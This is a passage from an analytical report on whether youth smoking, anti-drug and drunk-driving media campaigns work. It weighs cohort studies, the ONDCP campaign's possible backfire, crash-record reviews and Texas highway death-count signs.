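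Success at younger ages could also have biased the results against the campaign. Suppose the campaign stopped some risk-prone 15-year-olds in high-dose markets from smoking. They would still be nonsmokers at 18 and would enter the study, while similar teenagers in low-dose markets would already have started and be left out. The high-dose group would then contain more people likely to start at 19, and the campaign would look useless or even harmful, although it had delayed smoking by several years. The study can't test this possibility, and even if it is right, a delay is not the lasting change in norms that campaigners hope for.

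Florida offers a rougher test. The state cut the budget of its tobacco program, which included the original truth campaign, from $78 million to $1 million by 2003. *Changes in Youth Cigarette Use Following the Dismantling of an Antitobacco Media Campaign* (Dietz, Westphal and colleagues, 2010) compared telephone surveys of 1,800 young people taken before and after the campaign ended in 2001. Smoking had fallen by 31% during the campaign. It fell by another 15% by 2004, but by 2006 it had risen by 21% among those aged 16 and over.

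By then, nearly all the teenagers from the campaign years were too old for the survey. This suggests that the effect stayed with the people who had seen the advertisements and did not pass to later teenagers. If the campaign had created a durable norm, new teenagers should have learned it from older ones.

However, Dietz and colleagues used a one-sided test, which can detect a change only in the predicted direction. With the usual two-sided test, neither the 15% fall nor the 21% rise would be statistically significant. Young Floridians could also still see the national truth campaign, so their exposure to anti-tobacco advertising did not stop in 2001. In a 2005 statement, *New Study Shows Anti-Tobacco Advertising Campaigns Work and Should Be Continued*, the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids and two other health groups say that the tobacco companies stopped paying for the national campaign after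 2003.

### Other causes of the decline

Youth smoking in the United States peaked in the mid-1990s, several years before the truth campaign went national. The same statement lists higher prices, smoke-free workplaces and public places, limits on tobacco marketing, and state prevention programs as other important causes of the decline. The groups that issued it wanted more money for the campaign, so they had no reason to exaggerate the effects of other causes.

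In testing whether the truth campaign worked at all by comparing places, a change that affected the whole country equally is not a serious problem, because it would lower smoking in high-dose and low-dose markets alike. Causes that happened to be stronger where the dose was higher are a problem, because their effects could be mistaken for the campaign's. Estimating how much of the national decline the campaign explains is harder, because every other cause matters, including those that affected everyone.

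The truth studies handled price better than any other rival explanation. Both adjusted for cigarette prices and state spending on tobacco control, so they should not have mistaken the effect of a tax rise in a state with heavy exposure to the campaign for an effect of the advertisements. But neither CrimeSolutions nor the published summaries list adjustments for smoke-free laws or enforcement of age limits. If cities with good cable coverage also banned smoking in restaurants sooner, the bans may explain some of the 1.6 points. Colston and colleagues also adjusted for price, but not for smoke-free laws or the later laws that raised the minimum age to 21.

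*Enforcement of underage sales laws as a predictor of daily smoking* combines survey answers from 16,300 tenth graders in 2003 with data on cigarette prices, smoking policies, a media campaign and whether shops obeyed the age limit. A model like this can separate the effects of several causes only if they varied independently, so it can't fully do so where a state raised taxes, inspected shops and bought advertisements in the same year.

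Adjusting for laws could also understate a campaign's effect. If publicity helped to pass a law, as in Hornik and Yanovitzky's drunk-driving example, an analysis that attributes the whole effect to the law would miss the campaign's contribution. The 22% estimate could therefore be too high because it includes the effects of other measures, or too low because it leaves out indirect effects like this one.

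A teenager who would have smoked in 2000 might have vaped in 2018, so a fall in smoking doesn't always mean that fewer young people are addicted to nicotine. In the first cohort study of The Real Cost, the link between exposure to the campaign and smoking stayed the same when the researchers accounted for e-cigarettes and other tobacco products. This suggests that, at least until 2016, the campaign didn't just move teenagers from one product to another.

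For vaping, the FDA's claims go beyond its evidence. The number of American students who vape fell from 5.38 million in 2019 to 1.63 million in 2024, and the FDA says its study found evidence that the campaign contributed to this drop of nearly 70%. But the study began in August 2023 and measured who started vaping, not who stopped. Its findings may explain part of the last year's change, but they don't cover the first four years.

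Other measures were in force during those years. Lin, Abdelfattah and colleagues (2026), in *State-level Flavored E-cigarette Bans and Initiation Rates among Youths and Adults*, note that several states banned flavored e-cigarettes in 2020, while the federal government acted against flavored versions of one popular type. Dave, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *The Effect of E-cigarette Taxes on Substance Use*, found that young people's response to e-cigarette taxes seems to weaken over time. The number of students who vape has since fallen further, to about 1.44 million in 2025, according to the FDA's *The Real Cost E-Cigarette Prevention Campaign*, but we can't tell from that total which policy was responsible.

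### What teenagers believed about other teenagers

The best evidence linking truth to a perceived norm comes from a survey, funded by the foundation, in which 12- to 17-year-olds estimated how many people their age smoked (a descriptive norm). Newswise's *Youth Smoking Prevention Campaign Increases Accuracy of Teens Peer Smoking Perceptions* reports that the average estimate fell from 45% around the start of 2000 to 38% in late 2003. Teenagers with more exposure to truth gave lower estimates, while exposure to a tobacco company's own campaign was not linked to lower estimates.

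The advertisements might have caused this substantial seven-point shift by showing rebellious young people who didn't smoke, but actual smoking fell by about as much over a similar period. Teenagers may have noticed fewer classmates smoking, in which case the campaign may have changed the perceived norm only indirectly, by reducing smoking, or not at all. Teenagers also still greatly overestimated how many of their peers smoked. In 2002, 18% of students in the national school survey had smoked in the past month, less than half the share that teenagers guessed a year later.

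Davis and colleagues asked questions that came closer to measuring social approval. Students who often saw truth were more likely to reject the idea that young smokers have more friends. Among students at low risk of smoking, those who often saw the campaign were also more likely to disapprove of smoking by people their age. Students reported their own disapproval, not what they thought their friends would disapprove of. Those who remembered seeing more of the campaign were no more likely to say they would refuse a cigarette from a best friend.

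Evaluators of The Real Cost have paid even less attention to norms, although Aldukhail and colleagues note that the campaign's designers hoped to change them. According to the FDA's *The Real Cost Campaign*, its researchers measure awareness of the vaping advertisements, knowledge, attitudes, beliefs and behavior. The smokeless tobacco trial did measure some social beliefs, but after three years, boys in the campaign markets were no more likely than other boys to reject the idea that smokeless tobacco would help them fit in.

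## Cohort studies of campaigns that appear to have backfired

The National Youth Anti-Drug Media Campaign tried to keep young Americans from using marijuana and other drugs. Marijuana is not a technology, but this is one of the few national campaigns whose evaluators asked a large sample about norms over several years. They found that young people who remembered more of the advertising later held weaker norms against marijuana.

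### The campaign and its evaluation

The White House's Office of National Drug Control Policy (ONDCP) ran the campaign, which cost nearly $1 billion between 1998 and 2004, according to Hornik and Jacobsohn's *The Best Laid Plans* (2009). The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, reviewed the campaign's evaluation in *ONDCP Media Campaign* (2006) and reported that Congress set aside $1.225 billion for those years.

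From September 1999, the drug policy office bought enough advertising for the average young person to see 2.5 ads a week. Some ads taught ways to refuse drugs, some promoted alternatives such as sports, and others warned of consequences such as doing badly at school. After poor early results, the office switched in October 2002 to hard-hitting warnings about marijuana and ran almost nothing else for young people until early 2004.

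The government paid up to $42.7 million for an evaluation by the research company Westat and the University of Pennsylvania. Interviewers visited a national sample of young people aged 9 to 18 at home in four rounds about a year apart, interviewing 8,117, 6,516, 5,854 and 5,126 of them. The young people heard sensitive questions through headphones and answered on a touch screen. They also watched recent advertisements and said how often they had seen each one. A typical respondent remembered two or three anti-drug advertisements a week, counting every kind.

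Orwin, Cadell and colleagues (2006) report the final results in *Evaluation of the National Youth Anti-Drug Media Campaign*. Their norms index was based on questions about what parents and friends would expect the respondent to do about marijuana, an injunctive norm. They also separately analyzed young people's estimates of how many of their peers used marijuana regularly, a descriptive norm. That question was already part of the index, so the two results are not independent.

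### Weaker norms a year later

At any one interview, young people who remembered more advertising had no stronger intentions to avoid marijuana than those who remembered less. The evaluators then checked whether the amount of advertising that young people who had not yet used marijuana remembered at one interview predicted their answers at the next. They adjusted for many differences between the groups, including school grades, friends' marijuana use and taste for risk.

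| At the next interview | Less than 1 ad a month | 1 to 3 | 4 to 11 | 12 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-marijuana norms (index) | 104 | 89 | 84 | 85 |
| Thought few or no peers used marijuana regularly | 62.7% | 53.8% | 52.1% | 53.5% |
| Would definitely not use it in the next year | 83.0% | 77.8% | 77.6% | 80.1% |
| Had started using it | 10.4% | 12.2% | 11.8% | 12.1% |

(Columns show how often young people remembered seeing the campaign's television advertisements. Only the first two rows show a statistically significant relationship.)

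The most exposed group scored 19 points lower on the norms index than the least exposed group, a difference of about a fifth of a standard deviation. Young people who had seen more of the campaign were also less likely to think marijuana use was rare.

The best-known result uses a different measure of exposure, the number of anti-drug advertisements from any organization that young people remembered per month. Among those who remembered fewer than four, 82.3% later said they would definitely not use marijuana, compared with 78.4% of those who remembered 12 or more. But this measure barely changed when the campaign bought more or less advertising. When the evaluators counted only the campaign's own television advertisements, the difference in intentions could have been due to chance. The lesser-known result for norms is therefore better evidence about this campaign.

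Over the whole period, exposure did not significantly predict who started using marijuana. But in the last comparison, which covered the hard-hitting warnings of 2003, young people who had seen more of the warnings were significantly more likely to start. In 1,367 interviews with young people who already used marijuana, exposure was not clearly linked to quitting or cutting down.

The campaign also urged parents to supervise their children and talk to them about drugs, and parents who saw more of it said they talked more. The share of young people whose parents reported at least two such conversations in six months rose from 79% in 2000 to 85% in 2004. Over the same period, the share of young people who themselves reported two or more fell from 54% to 49%. Parents may have learned which answer was expected of them. Parents' exposure to the campaign had no overall effect on their children's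 norms or marijuana use.

### Did the warnings make marijuana look common?

The evaluators suspected that the advertisements unintentionally implied that marijuana use is common. The campaign's planners had intended to tell young people that most of their peers did not use drugs, but very few of the advertisements included this message.

Some of the results fit this explanation. When exposure and beliefs were measured at the same interview, the share who thought few peers used marijuana fell steadily with exposure, from 62.8% in the least exposed group to 55.9% in the most exposed. Exposure did not significantly predict later attitudes toward marijuana or confidence in refusing it. Reactance is therefore a less likely cause, because teenagers who resented the advertisements should have become more favorable to the drug. Most young people also liked the advertisements and did not think they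 exaggerated.

The explanation also depends on teenagers being more likely to try marijuana if they think it is common. Among those who thought at least some of their peers used it regularly, 21% had started using it a year later, compared with 9% of the others. But a teenager whose friends use marijuana has good reason to think it is common, and also has more chances to try it.

Even if that whole difference were causal, the effect on marijuana use would be small. Heavy exposure lowered the share who thought use was rare by about 9 percentage points, and believing that use was common raised the chance of starting by 12 points. Multiplying the two gives an increase of about 1.1 points, or one extra user for every 90 heavily exposed teenagers. The survey could not reliably distinguish such a small effect from chance.

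The timing fits the explanation less well. The evaluators suggested that harsher warnings strengthened the unintended message, which would explain the bad results in 2003. But the first significant harm followed exposure in 2000 and early 2001, when warnings about consequences made up less than a third of the advertising and then disappeared. In the next round, about 60% of the advertising was warnings, and the evaluators found no significant harm. Their broader idea that any anti-drug advertisement makes drugs look common could still be right, but then harm should have appeared in every round.

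### Reasons for doubt

In the table's lagged results, most of the difference is between young people who remembered almost no advertisements and everyone else, and the results do not get steadily worse with exposure. Orwin and colleagues dismissed a possible benefit that showed a similar pattern, arguing that seeing one advertisement a month is unlikely to have the same effect as seeing 12. The same argument weakens their evidence of harm. The least exposed group may have been unusual. In the comparison that linked the 2003 warnings to more marijuana use, very few of this group started using the drug, which the evaluators could not explain.

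Exposure was also self-reported. The evaluators asked about advertisements a year before they asked about marijuana use, so using the drug could not have made teenagers remember the advertisements. They also adjusted for traits related to curiosity about marijuana, such as a taste for risk, but teenagers who were already curious may still have been more likely both to notice the advertisements and to try the drug later.

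The number of comparisons is another problem. The evaluators had 48 lagged results, from six outcomes, two measures of exposure and four periods. By chance alone, about two or three should be statistically significant, split between benefit and harm. Seven were significant, and all seven showed harm. That is more than chance would usually produce, but the outcomes overlap and come from the same young people, so one unusual sample could account for several of the significant results.

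National trends don't settle whether exposure to the campaign weakened norms. The share of young people who remembered seeing it on television at least weekly doubled from 37% in 2000 to 74% in 2004, while average norms and perceptions of peers' use hardly changed. But even if exposure did weaken norms, the differences in the table imply that the national average would have fallen by only a few points on the index, which is within the survey's margin of error.

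Other researchers have drawn different conclusions from the survey. Scheier and Grenard (2010), in *Influence of a Nationwide Social Marketing Campaign on Adolescent Drug Use*, modeled how each person's awareness of the campaign and drug use changed with age. Among older teenagers, growing awareness was associated with less smoking and binge drinking, while the result for marijuana was in the same direction but not significant. Among younger ones, awareness and drug use rose together, as they would if both increased with age. *Health education interventions to reduce cannabis and tobacco smoking-related harms*, a 2026 review, describes a study of 2,993 adolescents in which liking the advertisements more predicted less marijuana use later, but only among those who were already users. Users who want to quit may like anti-drug advertisements more to begin with.

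The campaign probably did not reduce marijuana use, and it may have made the drug seem slightly more common. There is only weak evidence that it caused more teenagers to start using marijuana.

### The drug policy office's objections

GAO concluded that the evaluation was sound. It advised Congress to consider limiting the campaign's funding until the drug policy office had credible evidence that the advertising worked or another credible plan. Interviewers had checked the recall measure by showing young people an advertisement that never aired, and 11% claimed to have seen it, compared with 45% for advertisements that had aired. Young people also remembered an advertisement more often when the campaign had bought more airtime for it. These checks show that recall partly reflected real exposure, but they do not show that exposure changed norms.

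The survey had also missed about 30% of eligible households, mostly because people kept putting off the interview. GAO found no sign that this had biased the results. For example, in 2000, 7.2% of the young people reported using marijuana in the past month, the same share as in another national household survey. However, families with drug problems may have avoided both surveys.

The drug policy office objected that the evaluation was the wrong kind of study. According to GAO, the office said major advertisers rarely try to prove that an advertisement changed behavior, because it is so difficult. But in 2001, the office had promised that this evaluation would show how much the campaign contributed to changes in drug use. It had also sent an official to a 2002 meeting of outside experts, and GAO found no record of the official calling the method fundamentally flawed.

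Another objection was that repeated interviews about drugs might have made drug use seem common. GAO replied that the office should have stopped the study if it believed this, but that doesn't address whether the interviews had this effect. Young people with high and low exposure to the campaign had the same interviews, so the interviews alone can't explain a difference between them.

GAO also pointed to more favorable research. A South Dakota trial randomly assigned 45 high schools and the middle schools that fed them to different drug lessons or none. Students who saw anti-drug advertising at least weekly were less likely to use marijuana, but only if they had also received the full lessons with follow-up sessions. A study in Kentucky and Tennessee found that during the first six months of the new warnings, marijuana use fell among thrill-seeking teenagers but not among others. As GAO observed,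 a campaign can help some groups in some places and still have no benefit nationally. But the South Dakota trial randomized only the lessons, not exposure to the advertising, and the Kentucky and Tennessee study also relied on recalled exposure, so any doubt that recall casts on the evidence of harm applies to this evidence of benefit too.

The office's weakest argument was that teenage drug use had fallen by 19% between 2001 and 2005. In the school survey behind that claim, the decline had begun before the main phase of the campaign. GAO pointed out that teenage pregnancy and juvenile violence had also fallen since the early 1990s, so broader social changes may have contributed to all three. The office itself had written in 2001 that national surveys could not show whether the campaign had caused a change.

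Congress later cut the campaign's annual budget from $99 million in 2007 to $60 million in 2008.

### "Above the Influence"

In November 2005, the drug policy office relaunched the campaign as "Above the Influence". The new advertisements presented marijuana as an obstacle to teenagers' independence and ambitions.

Carpenter and Pechmann (2011), in *Exposure to the Above the Influence antidrug advertisements and adolescent marijuana use*, avoided relying on students' recall of the ads by using monthly advertising records from 210 media markets. They compared these records with students' answers in a national school survey from 2006 to 2008. In markets with more of this advertising, eighth-grade girls had 33% lower odds of having used marijuana in the past month (odds ratio 0.67, 95% confidence interval 0.52 to 0.87) and 24% lower odds of ever having used it. They found no significant link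 for boys or for students in grades 10 and 12.

The benefit appeared in only one of six groups, but it remains statistically significant after a correction for testing all six, which makes it less likely to be a fluke. The girls' alcohol use was unrelated to the advertising, so it is also less likely that the markets with more advertising simply had more cautious girls. HealthDay quotes the researchers' suggestion that most older students had already decided whether to try marijuana.

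Girls and the youngest teenagers were also among the groups in which the earlier campaign was most clearly linked to starting marijuana. They may respond more strongly to advertising of any kind, whether it helps or harms. Or one or both subgroup results may be wrong.

Slater, Kelly and colleagues (2011), in *Assessing Media Campaigns Linking Marijuana Non-Use with Autonomy and Aspirations*, studied "Above the Influence" in 20 communities alongside a local campaign with a similar message, "Be Under Your Own Influence". Young people who reported seeing more of the national campaign were less likely to take up marijuana, and the researchers saw no sign of the harm that the earlier version may have caused. This result rests on self-reported exposure, as does the evidence against the earlier campaign, according to passages quoted on the website Drug Policy Facts.

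The local campaign provides stronger evidence because the researchers randomly assigned communities and schools to receive it. By the last survey, students in communities assigned to the campaign were less likely to use marijuana (p = 0.026). The school component had no detectable effect, and neither component changed how fast marijuana use grew over the study.

The redesign therefore seems to have been an improvement, but it does not show that a campaign can repair a norm, because Carpenter and Pechmann studied marijuana and alcohol use. Slater and colleagues linked exposure to a stronger belief that avoiding marijuana fits with independence and personal goals, but that belief is a personal attitude rather than a norm.

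### "Think. Don't Smoke" and D.A.R.E.

Davis and colleagues, whose school survey linked remembering the truth campaign to less smoking, also asked about "Think. Don't Smoke", a television campaign by the tobacco company Philip Morris. Students who remembered it had stronger intentions to smoke soon but were not significantly more likely to start.

This comparison has the same weaknesses as the one for the truth campaign. But if teenagers who were curious about cigarettes had noticed every advertisement about smoking, remembering truth advertisements should also have been associated with more smoking, and it was associated with less. Different kinds of teenagers may still have noticed each campaign.

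If "Think. Don't Smoke" did harm, either its sponsor or its message could be the cause. The Truth campaign attacked the tobacco companies, while "Think. Don't Smoke" came from one of them and told teenagers what to do. Because the campaigns differed in both sponsor and message, comparing them can't show which mattered. Researchers could test this by showing teenagers the same advertisement under different sponsors' names, and different advertisements under the same name.

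The US government's anti-drug campaign also appeared to backfire, even though the government had no interest in selling marijuana, so this can happen without a sponsor's conflict of interest. The Real Cost was linked to less smoking although its advertisements mostly left out tobacco companies, so a campaign doesn't have to attack the industry to succeed. A bare instruction not to smoke is a plausible cause of the apparent backfire, because it invites reactance and offers little new information. But the sponsor may have influenced that choice of message too, since a tobacco company has a reason to avoid messages that would hurt its sales.

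Drug Abuse Resistance Education (D.A.R.E.) is a program in which American police officers teach schoolchildren to refuse drugs. Most evaluations of its original lessons found little or no lasting effect on drug use, rather than harm, although it too has a reputation for backfiring. An ineffective program still takes money and class time that schools could have spent on something that works.

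## Crash records before and after drunk-driving campaigns

Researchers who study drunk driving can count crashes in police records, so they don't have to rely on self-reports, as evaluators of the anti-drug campaigns did when measuring teenagers' marijuana use.

A driver can lie to an interviewer about drinking but can't easily hide a serious crash. Crash records also cover people who would refuse a survey, and they go back years before a campaign, so researchers can check whether crashes were already falling.

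The records are less exact about alcohol because the police don't test every driver, so researchers often count the kinds of crash that often involve drinking, such as single-vehicle crashes at night. In the Australian state of Victoria, about 38% of drivers killed or seriously hurt during "high alcohol hours" were over the legal limit, compared with less than 4% at other times. This method understates a campaign's effect because it also counts crashes that don't involve alcohol. If 38% of night crashes involve alcohol and a campaign prevents a quarter of those, night crashes fall by only about 10%.

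Crash records also contain nothing about norms, because they can't show why someone left the car at home.

### Eight studies and a median of 13%

Elder, Shults and colleagues (2004), in *Effectiveness of Mass Media Campaigns for Reducing Drinking and Driving*, reviewed only evaluations that measured crashes or blood alcohol, because what people remember or believe after a campaign may have little to do with how they drive. They also required that police enforcement and other prevention work stayed about the same during the campaign, or that the researchers adjusted for any change. Eight studies qualified. The median result was a 13% fall in alcohol-related crashes, with an interquartile range (the middle half of the results) of 6% to 14%.

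The individual results appear in the review's evidence tables, the Community Guide's *Reducing Alcohol-impaired Driving*.

| Campaign | Main theme | Crashes counted | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arizona, 1982 | Arrest and punishment | Fatal, at night | −16% |
| Arizona, 1982 | Arrest and punishment | Injury, at night | −7% |
| Arizona, 1982 | Arrest and punishment | Driver had been drinking | −13% |
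| Vermont, 1972–74 | Arrest and punishment | Fatal, driver had been drinking | 0% |
| Wichita, 1986 | Social and health consequences | Serious injury, ages 15 to 24 | −14% |
| Kansas City, 1986 | Social and health consequences | Serious injury, ages 15 to 24 | −6% |
| Victoria, 1989–92 | Social and health consequences | Serious injury or death, at night | −14% |
| New Zealand cities, 1995–97 | Social and health consequences | Serious injury, high alcohol hours | −7% |
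| Rural New Zealand, 1995–97 | Social and health consequences | Serious injury, high alcohol hours | −18% |

(Where the researchers had a comparison area or a comparison type of crash, the change is the difference from it.)

None of the nine estimates is a rise, but they come from only five campaigns, and three of the nine are from Arizona. The median fall would also drop from 13% to 7% if it included a 1970s English campaign that is listed in the evidence tables but missing from the published article's references. That campaign had a 2% fall on one measure and a 2% rise on another.

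The eighth study, in Adelaide, measured drivers' blood alcohol at the roadside. When the authorities spent more on publicity for breath tests that were already common, the share of drivers over the limit fell by 30% relative to an earlier year. Researchers in Vermont also tested drivers and reported a fall of 158%. The figure exceeds 100% because they added the 121% rise in the comparison counties to the 37% fall in the campaign counties (from 10 of 48 heavier drinkers over the limit to 9 of 69).

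Elder and colleagues write that no single study proves its campaign worked, but they think flaws in the methods are unlikely to explain the consistent direction of the results. They acknowledge that researchers may have published successes more readily than failures. The campaigns were also unusually good. Most used paid advertising, reached a large audience and ran where the police were already active against drunk drivers. Cheaper campaigns rely on free airtime, so broadcasters decide when to show the advertisements.

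Several campaigners tested their messages on the intended audience first, but the organizers of a Californian campaign for moderate drinking did not. Halfway through that campaign, more than a third of the people surveyed thought the advertisements promoted alcohol, and many mistook them for beer commercials.

### Young men in Wichita

From March to August 1986, a campaign in Wichita, Kansas, used television, radio, newspapers and billboards to discourage men aged 18 to 24 from driving after drinking. A national campaign of the same intensity would have cost about $25 million. The advertisements showed fairly mild consequences of drunk driving and what to do instead.

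In *Evaluating an Anti-Drinking and Driving Advertising Campaign With a Sample Survey*, Murry, Stam and Lastovicka (1993) compared Wichita with Omaha, Nebraska, which had no campaign. They analyzed monthly crash counts from January 1983 to September 1987 as an interrupted time series, a before-and-after comparison that also accounts for seasonal swings. They concluded that the campaign had reduced drunk driving and crashes among young men.

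The number of crashes was small, however. Among people aged 15 to 24, Wichita had about 20 serious crashes a month in the year before the campaign, nine of them at night. During the campaign, night crashes fell by 7%, or about four crashes in six months. They rose by 12% in Omaha, and that rise accounts for most of the 19-point difference between the cities.

Daytime crashes are a further check, since a campaign against drunk driving should mainly prevent crashes at night. In Wichita, the total number of serious crashes in this age group fell by 17%, more than twice the percentage fall at night, so daytime crashes must have fallen by about a quarter. The share of crashes that happened at night therefore rose from about 45% to 50%, and it rose by nearly the same proportion in Omaha. By this measure, the campaign made almost no difference, although nine crashes a month are too few to be sure.

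The survey results are more favorable to the campaign. The share of young male drivers who reported driving in the past month after four or more drinks fell from 35% to 28%, while it rose in Omaha. But after six months of hearing that drunk driving was wrong, young men may have become less willing to admit doing it.

Broadcasters in Kansas City, Kansas, showed the same advertisements as free public service announcements, which reached about half as much of the audience as in Wichita. Serious crashes there also fell about half as much (6% against 14%), as one would expect if the advertisements worked. But self-reported drunk driving fell almost as much as in Wichita.

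### Separating publicity from enforcement

Governments often advertise against drunk driving and send out more police at the same time. In September 1989, for example, police in Victoria expanded random breath testing from highly visible "booze buses", and in December the state's accident insurer launched television advertisements with graphic crash scenes and the slogan "If you drink, then drive, you're a bloody idiot".

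Cameron and Newstead (1996), in *Mass Media Publicity Supporting Police Enforcement and its Economic Value*, describe how their team tried to separate the effect of advertising on crashes from that of breath testing. The amount of advertising and the number of breath tests both varied from month to month, so the researchers could estimate how crashes changed with each while holding the other constant. They also adjusted for unemployment, alcohol sales, season and long-term trend.

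Viewers don't forget an advertisement the day it stops, so the researchers used a measure called adstock. Each week's adstock is that week's advertising plus 87% of the previous week's adstock. An advertisement therefore counts for half as much after five weeks. In the part of the model that concerns advertising, crashes are proportional to adstock raised to a small negative power:

crashes ∝ adstock^−0.025 (in Melbourne)

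Under this formula, doubling the adstock lowers crashes by about 2%. The researchers credit the advertising with a 14% fall, so most of that fall must come from the difference between having advertisements and having none. That part is the hardest to attribute to the advertising, because the advertisements began only three months after the extra breath tests did, and a recession followed. Critics argued that the evaluation had not properly accounted for either the testing or the recession. Under the model, other things being equal, crashes would also have increased over the years, even though cars were getting safer.

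New Zealand later ran similar advertisements while its economy and drunk-driving enforcement were fairly stable, and researchers there also estimated a fall in crashes. Other analysts of the New Zealand data estimated smaller effects.

A gap in Victoria's speed camera program allowed a cleaner comparison. From April to June 1990, the police hardly used the cameras after an intense nine-day burst, but heavy advertising about speeding continued. Crashes causing injury in Melbourne during low alcohol hours fell by 24% relative to the neighboring state of New South Wales. Publicity can evidently have an effect when there is little enforcement. But drivers had just seen the cameras in use and couldn't know that the police had mostly stopped using them, so the advertisements may have worked by making a fine seem likely. That would be deterrence rather than a change in norms, and the effect would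 probably fade once drivers noticed that nobody was being fined.

Researchers could better separate the effects of advertisements and checkpoints by randomly assigning towns to one, both or neither. The Vermont study came closest to this design in the 1970s. Some counties had the campaign with extra enforcement, some had the campaign alone and some had neither, but there were too few crashes and tested drivers to compare the counties reliably.

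### A second review and a pooled result of zero

Yadav and Kobayashi's systematic review (2015) updated the evidence to the end of 2013 and included 19 studies. In the eight studies that evaluated the media campaign separately, crashes or injuries fell by a median of 15.1%, with results ranging from no change to a 28.8% fall. Three of those eight studies (Wichita, Victoria and Arizona) were already in the earlier review, so the median is only partly new evidence.

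The median fall was only 8.6% in the second group of campaigns, where the police had stepped up enforcement and nobody had separated its effect from that of the advertising. The first group also ran alongside enforcement, including heavy breath testing in Victoria and New Zealand, and the two groups differed in place, period and quality of analysis, so the smaller fall doesn't show that enforcement weakens advertising. Results in the second group ranged from a 36.4% fall in alcohol-related deaths in Connecticut to a rise of 14.6 percentage points in the share of injured drivers in Bangkok who were over the limit.

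Yadav and Kobayashi then combined seven of the studies and found no effect, with a relative risk of 1.00 (95% confidence interval 0.94 to 1.06). This estimate and the median fall of 15.1% measure different things. For the pooled estimate, the reviewers mostly compared alcohol-related crashes as a share of all crashes before and after each campaign. In Wichita, the site of one of the seven studies, night crashes fell but their share of all crashes rose, so the city appears to have become about 12% more dangerous. The calculation also leaves out comparison areas such as Omaha. Three of the seven studies evaluated campaigns that came with extra enforcement, so the pooled figure doesn't isolate the effect of publicity. The reviewers say the studies differ too much to conclude that campaigns have no effect.

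Britain's College of Policing is more negative than either review. It says in *Drink-driving media campaigns* that campaigns have "no overall impact" on alcohol-related crashes or on the proportion of drivers under the influence. Its summary is based on one review of eight studies, probably the one by Elder and colleagues, since both give the same cost figures for Victoria and Kansas.

The College shows no calculation. The most likely explanation is that Elder and colleagues reported a median and never combined their studies into one estimate with a confidence interval. A median alone doesn't test for statistical significance, so a reader looking for a significant overall effect won't find one, but that doesn't mean the campaigns had no effect. On its page, the College also rates the effect as "some reduction" and says that the benefits of such campaigns exceed their costs. It reports no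 sign of a backfire in any of the studies.

The US panel behind the Community Guide judges the same evidence to be "strong" and recommends campaigns that are well planned, reach enough people and run alongside other prevention work. The search for that evidence ended in June 2000, according to the Guide's *Motor Vehicle Injury Alcohol-Impaired Driving*.

The data fit the American reading better than the British one, but "strong" overstates the evidence. A well-funded campaign in a place with active policing probably reduces alcohol-related crashes, perhaps by 5% to 15%. Even a 5% reduction could be worth the money, because serious crashes are so expensive. The Victorian campaign cost about $400,000 a month, and its evaluators estimated savings of $8.3 million a month, so it would have paid for itself even if they had overestimated its effect tenfold. There is little evidence about campaigns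 in places without enforcement, or about what happens to crashes after the advertising stops.

### Programs for young drivers

NHTSA, the US government's road safety agency, reports that the number of young drivers in fatal crashes who had been drinking fell by 61% between 1982 and 1998, and by 33% among drivers over 21. States passed many new drunk-driving laws in those years, so we can't tell from the trend what campaigns contributed.

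Controlled studies of campaigns for young people have had mixed results. In three Tennessee cities, a few months of paid advertising aimed at drivers aged 16 to 19 coincided with a 21.6% fall in their crashes, while crashes in a comparison county hardly changed. Yadav and Kobayashi rate this study as good, but it counted all crashes, including those of sober drivers. Serious injury crashes fell by 16.4%, a drop that could have been due to chance.

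A program for drivers aged 21 to 34 in and around Pueblo, Colorado, combined advertisements with lessons at workplaces. One slogan, "DUI: the $8866 Hangover", gave the estimated cost of a conviction for driving under the influence. Single-vehicle night crashes fell by 24.8% in the Pueblo area and rose by 4.0% in the rest of the state. The advertisements and lessons ran at the same time, so nobody can say which of them helped.

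In New Zealand, one analysis found that frightening advertisements had no effect on fatal crashes among men aged 15 to 34, their main target. It also estimated that the advertisements cut fatal crashes among women aged 25 to 34 by 70%, an effect too large to be believable, which casts doubt on the whole model.

Many schools and colleges campaign against drunk driving in person, with staged crashes, classes or student groups that ask members not to drink and drive. The programs can also teach teenagers to refuse a ride from a drunk driver, which matters even for those too young to drive. Crash records are a poor way to judge these programs, because a single school has few serious crashes and a refused ride leaves no record. Researchers need to ask students separately about driving drunk and riding with a drunk driver, since a program could change one and not the other.

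An Italian health authority added school campaigns and community conferences to its road safety publicity in 12 of 20 municipalities. Over five years, nonfatal road injuries fell by 0.5 per 1,000 people in those 12 and by 0.4 per 1,000 in the eight that had only the basic campaign. The extra work therefore had little measurable effect, and the researchers did not adjust for other changes in those years. In an American college program, the share of drivers over the legal limit fell from 2.6% to 1.3%, but NHTSA notes that with only 302 drivers, the drop could easily have been due to chance.

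### Death counts on Texas highways

Road safety messages can also cause crashes. The best evidence comes from electronic highway signs in Texas that displayed the state's road deaths so far that year, such as "1669 deaths this year on Texas roads". The count covered all road deaths, not just those involving alcohol. At least 27 states have shown similar messages since 2012, hoping to shock drivers into taking more care. Officials and drivers widely believed the messages worked.

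That belief is hard to test in most states because engineers show the death count when a sign has nothing more urgent to display. Traffic is usually lighter at those times, so crashes would be rarer even if the message did nothing. But from August 2012, Texas showed the count for only one week a month, the week before the state transportation commission met. The meeting schedule had nothing to do with road conditions, so the policy created a natural experiment, in which an outside rule assigns the treatment almost at random.

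In *Can behavioral interventions be too salient?* (2020), later published in *Science*, Hall and Madsen used data on 886 signs and all reported crashes from 2010 to 2017. They compared each stretch of road with itself at the same hour and weekday in other weeks of the month. For example, they compared crashes between 2 and 3 p.m. on Thursday, July 18, 2013, with crashes at that hour on the other three Thursdays that month. They then subtracted any difference between the same weeks in the two and a half years before the messages began.

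Crashes over the 10 kilometers after a sign were 1.36% more common in campaign weeks. This figure understates the effect of seeing the message, because many signs showed something else for part of the week and some showed the death count early. Hall and Madsen therefore scaled it up by how much more often the count actually appeared in campaign weeks. Suppose a sign displayed it 35% of the time in those weeks and 5% of the time in others, a difference of 30 percentage points. If that difference caused a 1.36% rise, then displaying the message all the time would cause a rise of

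1.36% ÷ 0.30 ≈ 4.5%

The percentages of display time in this example are invented, but 4.5% is the published estimate. Public Health Post's *Distracting Drivers* reports it and compares the effect to raising the speed limit by 3 to 5 miles per hour. The 2020 draft gives a range from 4.5% to 7.9%, depending on the assumptions. The scaling is valid only if campaign weeks affected crashes through the signs alone. The researchers also had records of the signs' messages for only some places and years.

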